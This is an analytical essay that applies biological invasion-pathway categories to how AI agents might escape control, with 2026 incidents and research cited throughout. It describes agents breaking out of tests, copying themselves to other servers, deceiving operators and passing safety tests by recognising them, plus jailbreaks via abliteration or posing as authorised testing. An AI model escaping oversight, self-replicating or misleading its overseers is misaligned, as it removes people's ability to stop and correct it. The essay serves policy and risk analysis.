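# Invasion pathway categories applied to the ways autonomous AI agents could end up uncontrolled

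## The six invasion pathways and what "uncontrolled" means for an AI agent

An alien species is an organism that lives outside its native range because people took it there, deliberately or by accident. Many die out, some settle without doing damage, and a minority spread and cause harm. Biologists classify these arrivals by pathway, the process that brings an organism from its native range, or from a place where people control it, to a place where nobody controls it. In 2026 a similar question arose about AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that can work towards a goal over many steps on their own. During tests, several agents did things on other people's computers that their operators had not intended. How might such an agent end up somewhere nobody can stop it, and do the ways it could get there fit the classes biologists already use?

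Two of those classes seem to fit AI agents. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download resembles a landowner who sets deer free, and an agent that gets out of a test resembles a mink that gets out of a fur farm. These likenesses may be superficial, depending on exactly what the biologists' terms cover and what "uncontrolled" means for software, which is much less obvious than what it means for an animal.

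### The pathway scheme

*Crossing Frontiers in Tackling Pathways of Biological Invasions* (Essl, Bacher and colleagues, 2015) describes invasions as beginning when people help living individuals or their propagules (seeds, eggs, spores) across a biogeographic barrier. A country can try to keep such organisms out species by species, using a list of known invasive species, or it can manage the routes they travel. A measure on a route works against whatever travels along it, including species that nobody has yet assessed. Essl and colleagues recommend using both approaches. One of their cases is the citrus longhorned beetle, which travelled in maple plants from China. European authorities regulated the maple trade, banning imports of those maples for several years, and exporters had to take steps to keep the beetle out of the plants.

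That practical aim shaped the classification. Some researchers have sorted dispersal events by their consequences for the organisms moved, but Essl and colleagues find that such insights are hard to turn into management. Philip Hulme and colleagues classified pathways with regulators in mind in *Grasping at the routes of biological invasions* (2008), the paper on which most later schemes build. They started from three mechanisms: an organism can arrive with a traded good, arrive on a transport vector (the carrier on which something travels, such as a ship's ballast water), or spread naturally from a neighbouring region where it is also alien. The three mechanisms divide into six pathways.

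| Pathway | Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Traded good | People deliberately introduce the organism into the open environment | Cane toads, which Australian officials set free in 1935 to eat beetles in sugar cane |
| Escape | Traded good | The organism leaves a place where people deliberately kept it, through accident, negligence or abandonment | American mink from European fur farms |
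| Contaminant | Traded good | The organism travels unintentionally in or on a particular good | Citrus longhorned beetle in maples |
| Stowaway | Transport vector | The organism travels unintentionally on a means of transport, whatever the cargo | Zebra mussels in ballast water |
| Corridor | Natural spread | The organism crosses by itself along built infrastructure that joins places previously separate | Red Sea rabbitfish in the Suez Canal |
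| Unaided spread | Natural spread | The organism moves on, without human transport, from a place it has already invaded | Ruddy ducks, which flew to the European continent from Britain |

A contaminant differs from a stowaway in its connection to the cargo. The beetle depends on the maple, so an inspector who knows what is in the crate knows what to look for. The mussel larva can arrive with a ship carrying any cargo or none, so only a rule about the ship itself would help.

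In 2014 the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on the subject, adopted a more detailed, hierarchical version of the scheme. *Invasion pathways at a crossroad* (2015) records that its parties had also agreed to identify, prioritise and manage invasion pathways by 2020. The scheme's developers had tested it on existing databases before it was adopted. According to Essl and colleagues, 99 per cent of the pathway data in a global database of invasive species matched one of the scheme's categories directly, compared with 79 per cent in a European database and 81 per cent in a British one. The rest needed interpretation, and some of the older terms fit more than one new category.

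The scheme works well enough for biologists to use, but its categories can be hard to tell apart. An alien species found at the far end of a canal was a stowaway if it travelled on a hull or in a ballast tank, but if it swam, the canal was its corridor. Often nobody knows which happened. Essl and colleagues say that for most accidental arrivals, assessors choose the most likely pathway afterwards, frequently from assumptions about the species' ecology rather than hard evidence. They also surveyed 238 databases of alien species and found that only 20 per cent (for land species) to 36 per cent (for marine species) consistently recorded even whether an introduction was intentional.

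Unaided spread poses a different problem, because a river that stops one species may not stop another. Researchers also disagree about whether such arrivals belong in the scheme. Gilroy and colleagues argued in 2016 that species which disperse naturally, through a corridor or unaided, should count as native in their new home. Hulme, Bacher and colleagues replied in *Blurring alien introduction pathways risks losing the focus on invasive species policy* (2017) that the proposal was "not only unworkable but also unwise". The underlying disagreement is about how long humans remain responsible for an organism once it travels under its own power, and a similar question arises for software that can copy itself.

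### Intention as a gradient

Release and escape have separate rows in the table, but the boundary between them can be unclear. Hulme and colleagues warned in 2008 that intention is a matter of degree. In their example of a garden pond, a flood may wash ornamental plants into the wild, or the owner may throw surplus weeds into a stream.

Nobody wanted the flood, whereas the owner with the armful of weeds meant to throw them into the stream, though probably without thinking about whether they would take root downstream. Both cases are escapes under the definitions above, because people had kept the plants in a pond and the owner used the stream to get rid of the weeds, not to grow them. But the second case is close to a release. Other cases fall in between, such as an owner who digs a pond on a flood plain after a neighbour has warned against it.

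Whether a person means the organism to leave is separate from whether they mean it to live where it ends up. The officials who freed the cane toads meant both, the owner of the flooded pond meant neither, and the owner at the stream meant only to get rid of the weeds. A classification that only separates "deliberate" from "accidental" has to draw the line somewhere among these cases, and if legal duties depend on that line, people will arrange their conduct to fall on the side that suits them. The same difficulty arises with a developer who intends to publish a model but does not intend what a stranger's agent later does with it.

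### Models, weights and agents

This kind of AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. The weights are a very large file that does nothing by itself, but anyone with the file and enough hardware can run as many copies of the model at once as the hardware allows.

An AI agent is such a model running with tools, memory and computing power, able to take many steps towards a goal without a human approving each one. Scientific American describes agents similarly. The tools can include email, a web browser and the means to write and run code, so an error can have consequences beyond a single conversation, as The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* points out.

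Who can switch an agent off depends largely on where the weights are. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it owns or rents, and customers send requests to them. The developer can refuse a request, slow a customer down or withdraw the model altogether. A government can force it to do so. AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* recounts how the US Commerce Department suspended worldwide access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Some of an agent's software may run on the customer's own machine, but an agent that needs the hosted model for every step can't continue once the developer cuts off access.

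An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. The developer can later remove the file from its own site, but it cannot recall the copies or shut them off, and it generally will not know who is running them or for what. This lack of control can sometimes help. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that distributes open models, and the platform's security staff wanted AI help reading the attack logs. AI Central reports that the commercial models refused on safety grounds, so the staff ran open-weight models on their own machines, where no developer could stop them.

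An agent built on open weights is not necessarily uncontrolled. Hugging Face's staff could turn off their own copy at any time. The developer had lost control of the model, but the people running it had full control of the agent. The word "control" can refer to either relationship.

### When is an agent uncontrolled?

Press reports in 2026 mostly used the word "rogue", which does not help much. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* calls the word fuzzy and quotes Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers who tracked misbehaving agents on the cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent. Her definition is roughly an agent that acts outside the bounds of its task. For example, if she asks an agent for her bank balance but forgets to supply the login, it should not hack the bank. By that standard, an agent is rogue as soon as it steps outside its task, even if its operator is watching and could end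 the run at once.

A technology law scholar objects to the word for this reason in Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026). The scholar argues that headlines about agents "going rogue" suggest the agents were beyond their makers' control, when the makers had failed to specify limits and should not have been surprised that the software tried every option. This is a good argument about who was to blame for the incidents of 2026, but it applies less to an agent running on machines its maker cannot reach, where better instructions would come too late.

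Official definitions divide along the same line. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST (technical standards), the NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity), published voluntary practices for what they call control incidents, a term based on authority. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes these incidents as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits of their task or of human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI bases its definition on power. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

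Whether the July agents count as uncontrolled depends largely on how one reads the "or" in the panel's wording. If failure to constrain an agent is enough, they qualified for several days, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, speaks of "significant loss of control events". If people must also have lost the ability to stop the agents, the case is much weaker. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* takes the stricter view: OpenAI began shutting the runs down once its monitoring had flagged the activity, and somebody else was paying for every machine the agents had touched.

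That October, Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI risk, proposed a finer division in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026): breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He worried that without these distinctions people would talk past each other, overreact to some things and neglect others.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Criminals do it every day. Sourbut puts the worldwide cost in the trillions of dollars a year, but considers the problem "largely manageable". In a breakout, an agent crosses the boundary of the environment in which its operator placed it, while the operator still holds the weights and can shut it down. Breaking in and breaking out have both happened, and in the July case they happened together, but they can also happen separately. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute,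 the agents had internet access from the start, so those that acted against real people and projects did not need to break out first. Among other actions, they tried to trick people into inserting malware into an open-source software project, as Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes.

Full escape means that an agent runs on computers its developer does not control, so the developer cannot shut it down. Sourbut regards both full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical but perhaps near. The term "insider" comes from personnel security, which deals with trusted staff who turn out to be a risk. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) applies concepts from that field to AI systems that take over tasks from people. An AI insider would do harm from a position its organisation had given it. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* had earlier made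 a related distinction between a model running on hardware outside its developer's control and a rogue deployment within the developer's own company.

An uncontrolled agent is a running agent that no responsible person or organisation can reliably stop. Neither a break-in nor a breakout is enough to make an agent uncontrolled. Even full escape may not be enough, if the agent is on rented machines and the cloud company that owns them finds out and shuts it down. The definition includes "reliably" because a switch is of little use to someone who does not know there is anything to switch off. Hugging Face locked the July agents out on the 13th, but they carried on inside OpenAI's own systems until the 19th, even though the means to stop them were available throughout. An insider agent that nobody suspected could carry on for longer.

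Biologists use "escape" for any departure from a place where an organism is kept, so it would cover both breakout and full escape in Sourbut's terms. For a mink the two are practically the same event, because the farmer loses control of the animal as soon as it gets through the fence. But an agent can break out while its operators still have control of it. Only full escape closely resembles the mink's situation, and Sourbut still classed it as hypothetical in October 2026. Insider infiltration has no obvious place in the biological scheme, because the agent need never leave.

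Does the distinction between release and escape fit AI agents, if release means openly publishing agentic models and escape means unintended spread from tests and deployments? If so, do the two routes need different controls, with permits and liability for those who release models, and containment duties and rules on carriers for accidental spread?

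## What stands for the organism, the border and captivity

The pathway depends on what escaped and what it escaped from. Both are obvious when a mink gets out of a fur farm, but not when software escapes.

Suppose a hobbyist downloads an open-weight model, builds a coding agent on it and leaves the agent running overnight. The agent reads an instruction on a web page for any agent that sees it to copy itself to another machine and post the same instruction elsewhere. The agent does both. By morning a copy is running on a stranger's server, and the hobbyist doesn't know it exists.

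### Four candidates for the organism

If the organism is the weights, the developer released them on the day of publication, and that night's events are only onward spread. If it is the agent software (the program around the model, with its instructions and memory), the hobbyist made it, kept it on one computer and lost it, which is an escape. If it is a single running instance, nothing has left, because the hobbyist's instance is still on the hobbyist's computer and the one on the stranger's server started there.

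The line of text could also stand for the organism, with the agents as its hosts. It came in with a web page, so it is a contaminant if it occurs only on pages of a certain kind, such as programming help, and a stowaway if it can travel in any text.

Writers on evolving AI do not agree on a unit either. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, works out when a safety guarantee for one agent also holds for its descendants, which may inherit weights, code, instructions or working state. The blogger bturtel, in *Darwin’s LLMs*, picks a unit smaller than the model, namely the traits and patterns of weights that make people more likely to copy it. Inspectors could not impound such a unit, though it may suit the study of evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want assessors to examine a larger unit, the model together with the agentic system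 around it.

For pathways, it is most useful to treat the running agent as the organism, meaning the model, software and memory operating together. The running agent acts on other people's computers, and somebody needs to be able to stop it. The weights are then its seed, while the self-copying instruction is closer to a parasite, which can pass between agents that stay where they are. This choice also allows the hobbyist's case to count as an escape even though the hobbyist's own instance stayed at home, because biologists count seeds and eggs as well as adults. A garden plant escapes when its seeds blow over the wall, even if the plant itself is still in its bed.

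The choice weakens the comparison between release and open publication. A developer who publishes weights releases seed, and many people who download it will run an agent on their own machine and switch it off when they finish. If one of those agents gets out, it escapes from the downloader, which is a separate event with its own pathway.

Biologists draw a similar distinction. In *Primary and secondary invasion pathways*, Canavan, Avery and colleagues call a pathway primary when it takes a species across a biogeographical or jurisdictional boundary, and secondary when it spreads the species within that boundary afterwards. Zebra mussels reached the North American Great Lakes in ballast water, then travelled between inland waters on pleasure boats and their trailers. Secondary movements are less well recorded and mostly neglected in regulation. They can also begin before any wild population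 exists. Ornamental moss balls from Ukraine carried zebra mussels into pet shops across the United States, and whether the mussels reached open water depended on how buyers emptied their aquariums.

### Breeders, ecosystems and feral AI

Comparisons between AI and invasive species are older than the incidents of 2026. Rainey (2023) warned that self-replicating AI systems could spread rapidly beyond human control, and likened the threat to "viruses or other invasive organisms". In 2026 the press made the comparison when covering a study of evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, puts the phrase in quotation marks, but the article doesn't attribute it to anyone. The article's examples are bacteria that resist antibiotics and pests that survive pesticides.

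The study, "Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution", is by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry and appeared in the journal PNAS. Open Forum's account of it, *The evolution of AI* (2026), explains that evolution needs neither DNA nor cells. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. In ecosystem scenarios, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. The remedies include controls on replication and treating model variants as genetic material.

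This theory mainly covers what happens once agents reproduce outside anyone's control. An invasion biologist would first ask how they got there. The philosopher Maarten Boudry comes closest to an answer in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where he says in passing that some AI systems will probably go feral one day, either through accidental releases or because malicious people release them deliberately. Biologists would call his "accidental releases" escapes.

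Boudry and Simon Friederich had earlier made their own distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reprints their abstract, in which they argue that AI need not become selfish as long as people with foresight select it for docility. They also accept that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

Müller and his co-authors replied that this assumes central control over copying. Where weights and agent templates are public, copying is easy and many people with different aims do the selecting, which, in a passage Boudry quotes, "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also came from countless breeders with their own preferences, and that this was still breeding. The two sides are partly talking about different organisms. Nobody controls the copies of published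 weights, but a running agent normally has a user who can turn it off.

The study also argues that incomplete containment selects for whatever can get around it, as antibiotics select for resistance. Boudry accepts this and expects feral AI to be very hard to stamp out, but he predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe. He also doubts that the danger is close. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose coding agents rewrite themselves, humans chose the tests that largely determine which agents produce new versions.

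*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites one paper in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt to do so, and another in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. It concedes that evolution did not produce this ability. This concession matters more for a pathway scheme than the dispute does, because an agent can get out of a test without any evolutionary history, just as the first mink on a fur farm could get through a hole in the fence.

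### Captivity, border, goods and carriers

A commenter on Boudry's essay objected that wolves are wild, not feral, and that AI can only ever be feral because it has never been wild. An AI agent has no native range. Somebody built it and started it, so every pathway ultimately begins in captivity, whereas most stowaways and contaminants in biology were never captive.

AI agents have no native range, so the border that matters most for them is the point at which an agent becomes uncontrolled. National borders matter less, though they can still determine which government can order a hosting company to shut an agent down. Biologists also have some choice of border. Canavan and colleagues note that movement between two European Union countries can count as primary or secondary, depending on whether one uses national borders or the Union's. They recommend considering who can act on a boundary when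 choosing it.

Captivity is any arrangement in which somebody deliberately keeps an agent for a purpose and can stop it. Under the Convention's categories, farmed and working animals are captive, so an agent that works for a customer on the open internet can be captive too, much as a sheepdog is on an unfenced hill.

A traded good is something a person chooses to acquire, such as a software package or a machine image (a complete, ready-to-start copy of a computer's disk). A means of transport moves whatever is on it. Backup services and migration tools move data this way, and their operators seldom look at the contents.

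| In biology | For AI agents | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | A running agent: model, software and memory together | It can leave by copying itself, without moving |
| Seed | The weights, or a saved agent that is not running | Someone or something has to start it |
| Parasite | A self-copying instruction | It consists of text, and its hosts are agents |
| Native range | None | Every agent starts in somebody's keeping |
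| Captivity | A person or organisation keeps the agent for a purpose and can stop it | The agent may be working on the open internet |
| Border | The point beyond which nobody responsible can reliably stop the agent | It does not appear on a map, and it moves when an operator loses or regains control |
| Traded good | A package, model file or machine image that someone chooses to acquire | The buyer can copy it for others at once |
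| Means of transport | A service that moves data whatever the data contain | Some packages are both good and carrier |
| Corridor | A new link between networks that used to be separate | All digital infrastructure is built |

### The decision key

Biologists have a decision key for the Convention's categories. The first question is whether people transported the species to the new region or it dispersed there under its own power. If it dispersed, the next question is whether it used a built corridor such as a canal or tunnel. If people transported it, the next question is whether they meant to. Intentional transport counts as release if people wanted the species in the open environment, and as escape if they wanted it in a confined or managed situation. A species transported unintentionally is a contaminant if it has an ecological connection with the goods or organisms that people were moving,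 and otherwise a stowaway.

The key's first question, about transport by people, gives the wrong result when applied literally to AI agents. For the American mink, that transport was the shipment to Europe, which came before the animal got through the fence. An agent that copies itself out of a test has had no earlier shipment, so it would be classed as natural dispersal, and almost nothing an agent did by itself could count as an escape. The categories also overlap. Every agent starts in somebody's keeping, so one that leaves inside a software package has both escaped and travelled as a contaminant.

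Asking the same questions in a different order solves both problems:

1. Did someone carry the agent to where it now runs without knowing it? If so, it was a contaminant if it had a connection with a particular good, and a stowaway if it had none.
2. If nobody did, was the agent in someone's keeping when it set out? If so, it was a release if the keeper meant to let it go, and an escape if not.
3. If it was already uncontrolled, did it cross by a link that people had built between separate networks? If so, the link was a corridor, and otherwise the spread was unaided.

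Whether something counts as an escape depends on its keeper's intention. The biologists' key lists animals from fur farms as escapes even when someone let them out without authority. Weights that a thief copies and posts online have therefore escaped, even though the thief acted deliberately. The key also has a subcategory for research facilities, with laboratory mice as the example, and an agent under test belongs there.

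Even specialists can apply the question about confinement differently. Canavan and colleagues list lantana, a shrub brought to Africa and Asia as an ornamental, under release, but the key puts plants that get out of cultivation, including ornamentals, under escape. Someone who sells a shrub for other people's gardens expects the buyers to look after it, and a developer who publishes weights for use on other people's machines could say they expect the same of users.

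### One coding agent in six versions

The scenarios below all involve a hypothetical small firm with a coding agent that repairs faulty software. The firm owns the weights, and the model is small enough to run on an ordinary rented server. In each scenario, a copy of the agent ends up running where nobody responsible can reliably stop it.

| What happens | Answers in the reordered key | Pathway |
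|---|---|---|
| The firm starts a copy on servers that the agent pays for from its own account, then destroys the firm's login | Nobody carried it unknowingly; the firm was keeping it and meant to let it go | Release |
| During a test, the agent gets through a faulty network rule and copies itself to a stranger's server | Nobody carried it unknowingly; the firm was keeping it and meant to go on doing so | Escape |
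| The firm sells a customer a machine image that the agent helped to build. The agent and its start-up script are still inside, and it starts when the customer does | The firm and the customer carried it unknowingly, in a good it had worked on | Contaminant |
| A contractor moves the firm's old servers with a tool that copies whole disks. A forgotten copy of the agent is on one of them and starts after the move | The contractor carried it unknowingly, and any disk would have done | Stowaway |
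| An uncontrolled copy is running in one company's network. After a merger, engineers link that network to another, and the agent crosses | Nobody was keeping it; it used a new link | Corridor |
| An uncontrolled copy on an abandoned server breaks into another server over the ordinary internet | Nobody was keeping it; it used no special link | Unaided spread |

The firm's release is rather artificial because few firms would want this outcome, but Cadotte takes the deliberate release of self-replicating agents seriously as a threat. The last two rows are the hardest to tell apart, because they differ in whether the route is natural, like a river, or built, like a canal, and all of the internet is built. "Corridor" is therefore useful only where a particular link has an owner who could close it. Both rows start with an agent that is already uncontrolled, so for AI neither pathway can explain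 a first arrival.

### Four differences that strain the translation

A weights file does nothing until a person or program runs it. It is more like a virus, which, as bturtel points out, cannot reproduce without a host, than a seed, which can sprout on wet soil. This weakens the analogy most for release, at least where release means publication, because the developer's act alone produces no running agent. Contaminant and stowaway hold only if something starts the agent on arrival, as the script does in the machine image. Otherwise, the weights on a migrated disk stay inactive. Escape holds for an agent that starts its own copy, but a thief who takes the file does not yet have a running agent. Corridor and unaided spread are unaffected because they concern agents that are already running.

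Copies of an agent are exact and cost almost nothing to make. A farm that loses a mink has one mink fewer, but a firm whose agent copies itself out has as many agents as before, so counting them would not reveal that one got out. Catching one copy does not undo the event, because there may be others. All six categories can still describe how a particular copy got where it is, but they do not work as labels for a whole population, since identical copies may have arrived by several routes.

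Exact copying gives inspectors one advantage, because a scanner that recognises a file can find it in any package until the file changes. In an example from Cadotte, a coding agent copies itself to divide up a large task, and each copy can revise the instructions and working notes it inherited.

An operator can switch off a hosted agent remotely, even when the agent's software is on someone else's server, whereas a mink farmer has no such control over an escaped mink. Selling access to a hosted model is therefore not a release. The escape category applies only partly, because the operator can still end a breakout. The contaminant and stowaway categories also apply only partly to agents that depend on a hosted model, because these agents have travelled but are uncontrolled only while nobody notices them. Corridor and unaided spread begin with an agent that no one can reliably stop, so this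 difference does not affect them.

The fourth difference is that an agent can look for its own way out, perhaps as a step towards finishing its task. Animals test fences too, but an agent can also read about how its containment works and send its operators misleading messages. In this scheme, "unintended" describes only what the humans meant. Escape still applies well with that meaning, as do corridor and unaided spread, which never depended on human intention. Contaminant and stowaway still describe what the carriers knew, but they help an inspector less, because an agent that can choose its carrier may choose one that nobody is checking. By contrast, the citrus longhorned beetle travelled to Europe in maples, so the authorities there could regulate the maple trade.

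This difference matters most for the release category. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people. If an agent misled an employee into posting its weights without permission, the release would be unauthorised and would therefore count as an escape. But suppose the agent behaved well in its safety tests only because it recognised them as tests, and the firm's managers then published the weights because of the results. The key would classify this as a release, because the managers meant to publish and the key has no question about whether the agent misled them.

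## Deliberate release: publishing the weights of agentic models

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other people still have to take several steps before an agent exists that nobody can stop, and most of those steps require a decision.

### From a posted file to an uncontrolled agent

The developer publishes the model's weights. Other people download them, and some pass on copies or modify the model, for example by training it further for one kind of work or compressing it to run on cheaper machines. Someone connects one of these versions to agent software, gives it tools and accounts, and starts it on a computer they own or rent. Later that person stops watching it, or perhaps they never watched it.

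| Step | Does it need a human decision? | Who could stop an agent at this point |
|---|---|---|
| The developer posts the weights | Yes, the developer's | No agent exists yet |
| Others copy and modify them | Yes, from each person who does so | No agent exists yet |
| Someone adds tools, memory and computing power, and starts the agent | Yes, the first time. A running agent may set up further copies itself | The person who started it and the owner of the computer |
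| Supervision ends or never begins | No, forgetting is enough | The owner of the computer, if they notice |
| The agent keeps running | No, as long as some account pays for the machine | Possibly nobody |

The fourth step determines the pathway, because the reordered key is based on what the agent's keeper intended, not on what the developer wanted at publication.

The third step has become easy because programmers give away agent software as well as models. The best-known example in 2026 was OpenClaw. It connects a language model to lasting memory, tools, a schedule and messaging channels (*Agents of Chaos*). The research group Bau Lab could start one of its OpenClaw agents on a rented machine with a single command (*OpenClaw AI Agents*). A rival, Hermes Agent, appeared in February and later overtook OpenClaw in daily use on one popular platform (*Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*).

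Open agent software does not require an open model. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw*, a package for running such agents around the clock, lets users choose between an open model on their own machine and a hosted one. The developer can cut off an agent that its owner has forgotten only if the agent uses a hosted model.

### How capable the published models are

How well an agent could function without the people running it depends partly on its model. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was eight points on its index, which combines many benchmarks, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

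The gap in cyber skills between open and closed models matters more for an agent that might break into other people's computers. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The strongest open model tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published in June. It matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier on simulated network attacks, where an agent has to keep a plan going over many steps. AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models had made in April.

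By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open models in cyber skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts its lag at six to seven months. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap had widened since July. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from May, found that it was almost twice as large on private benchmarks.

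Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, covers a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest closed American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the two agencies concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in.

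These tests measure how well an agent performs the tasks it is given. They do not measure whether it would leave its operator's control or could keep itself running afterwards, which researchers study separately in experiments on self-replication.

Hardware also limits which models an uncontrolled agent could use. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the largest open models have nearly three trillion parameters, and models of that size need expensive specialised machines. Smaller models run on home computers but are further behind the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. An uncontrolled agent could use a strong model in a data centre, where the owner might notice it, or a weaker one on a neglected home computer.

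Most users of open models probably reach them through companies that host them, rather than run them privately. These companies can cut off a customer much as a closed developer can. Gillin cites figures from Vercel, whose gateway passes customers' requests to companies hosting many different models. Open-weight models' share of the gateway's traffic rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026.

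### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall the model, watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users or repair a safeguard that fails. AISI points out that these losses are permanent. Safeguards trained into the model, which make it refuse harmful requests, remain after release, but people who have the weights can often remove them easily.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes abliteration, a technique that stops a model from refusing anything. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 results. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Safeguards did little to restrict even unmodified models in the official tests. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals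 by asking again, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

Mindgard also used conversation alone to get an earlier Kimi model to drop its restrictions, without changing the weights. The model then wrote instructions for a second assistant with fewer limits than its own. The same method can work on closed models, but their developers have a chance to notice and respond, while Moonshot could not see this happening to a copy on somebody else's computer.

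The thousands of models from which people have deliberately removed a safeguard do not necessarily count against Boudry and Friederich's case for domesticated AI. An abliterated model refuses its user less often, which makes it more obedient. This helps criminals but does not by itself make an agent more likely to escape its owner's control. The narrower concern about uncontrolled agents is that if a developer had trained a model not to copy itself without permission, a user could presumably train that out as well.

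Developers who offer a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights have a short time in which they can still decide to withhold them. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two governments' preliminary results came out on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

### The operation against Taiwan

In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream described an attack by a team of AI agents on an Asian government. Dream did not name the government, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan's, and Taiwan's digital ministry then confirmed that agencies had been attacked in July.

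The most detailed figures come from Dream, through press reports. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that up to eight agents worked in parallel through 12 waves of attack, took control of 85 government accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents switched tactics when blocked and checked one another's findings. They exploited familiar weaknesses, such as predictable passwords, and found no new kinds of flaw. Lagonsin writes that the campaign also "moved into" a nuclear safety agency, but *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions only a scan of that agency for weaknesses. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders could not check the details.

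The headline of SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) attributes more autonomy to the agents than the evidence supports. The ministry described the attack as hybrid, partly manual and partly carried out by agents such as OpenClaw. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted in The Straits Times, said that "there's still a human in there somewhere", because somebody had to choose the target and set the objective.

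It is also unclear whether the attackers used open weights. SecureWorld names the agent software as OpenClaw and Hermes, which are both open source. It also refers to open-source models, but does not name any. Lagonsin describes the models only as "public", which could include a hosted model that anyone can pay to use. The attackers overcame the models' refusals by presenting the work as authorised security testing. This can work on both hosted and open-weight models, but someone with the weights could have removed the refusals altogether. The case is therefore weak evidence about open weights, though it is good evidence of what people do with open agent software.

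It also didn't produce an uncontrolled agent, as far as anyone has reported. The agents worked towards an operator's objective, and nobody has described them carrying on after the operator had finished. An agent inside someone else's system is still under control if its operator controls it, even though the system's owner doesn't. In Sourbut's terms this was breaking in, without a breakout or an escape.

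### Personal agents left running

The route in the table is closer to an owner losing interest than to an attacker carrying out a plan. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 post discussed on the forum LessWrong, starts from the fact that a few text files define an OpenClaw agent. These files hold its name, character and instructions, and total about 50 kilobytes. The weights of a large model might take up a terabyte, but an agent that relies on a model hosted elsewhere doesn't need to copy them. It can copy everything that makes it distinctive in about a second.

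In the post's harmless example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud service. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to rent a server, installs the software, copies its files across and starts the second agent. If Alice forgets about the copy, nobody is supervising it, although the cloud company can still turn it off.

Money limits how long such a copy could last. The post lists free hosting, a card number the owner left with the agent, odd jobs, donations and scams as ways a copy could keep running. Many attempts by agents to earn money had failed by then, though some had worked. People might also help a copy survive because it persuaded or paid them, or for ideological reasons.

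Several parties could shut down an unwanted agent, including the hosting company, the provider of its model and the services that handle its payments. They would have to notice it first, and on a server it looks much like any other web application that sends requests to a language model. According to the post, stopping the agent could be anywhere from simple to very difficult. The worst case combines an open model with hosting spread over many people's machines, so that no single company can shut it down. The likely damage resembles that of computer viruses: fraud, spam, wasted computing power and cleanup costs. The post describes such an agent as much less dangerous than a model that copies its own weights, but likely to arrive sooner.

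One reader thought this too relaxed, because providers could not reach an agent that was able to fall back on a local open model. The post's author agreed that this would make shutdown much harder, but put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20 per cent, excluding scams started by people. A major reason was that open models were then too poor at long tasks, so the few companies hosting better models could still intervene.

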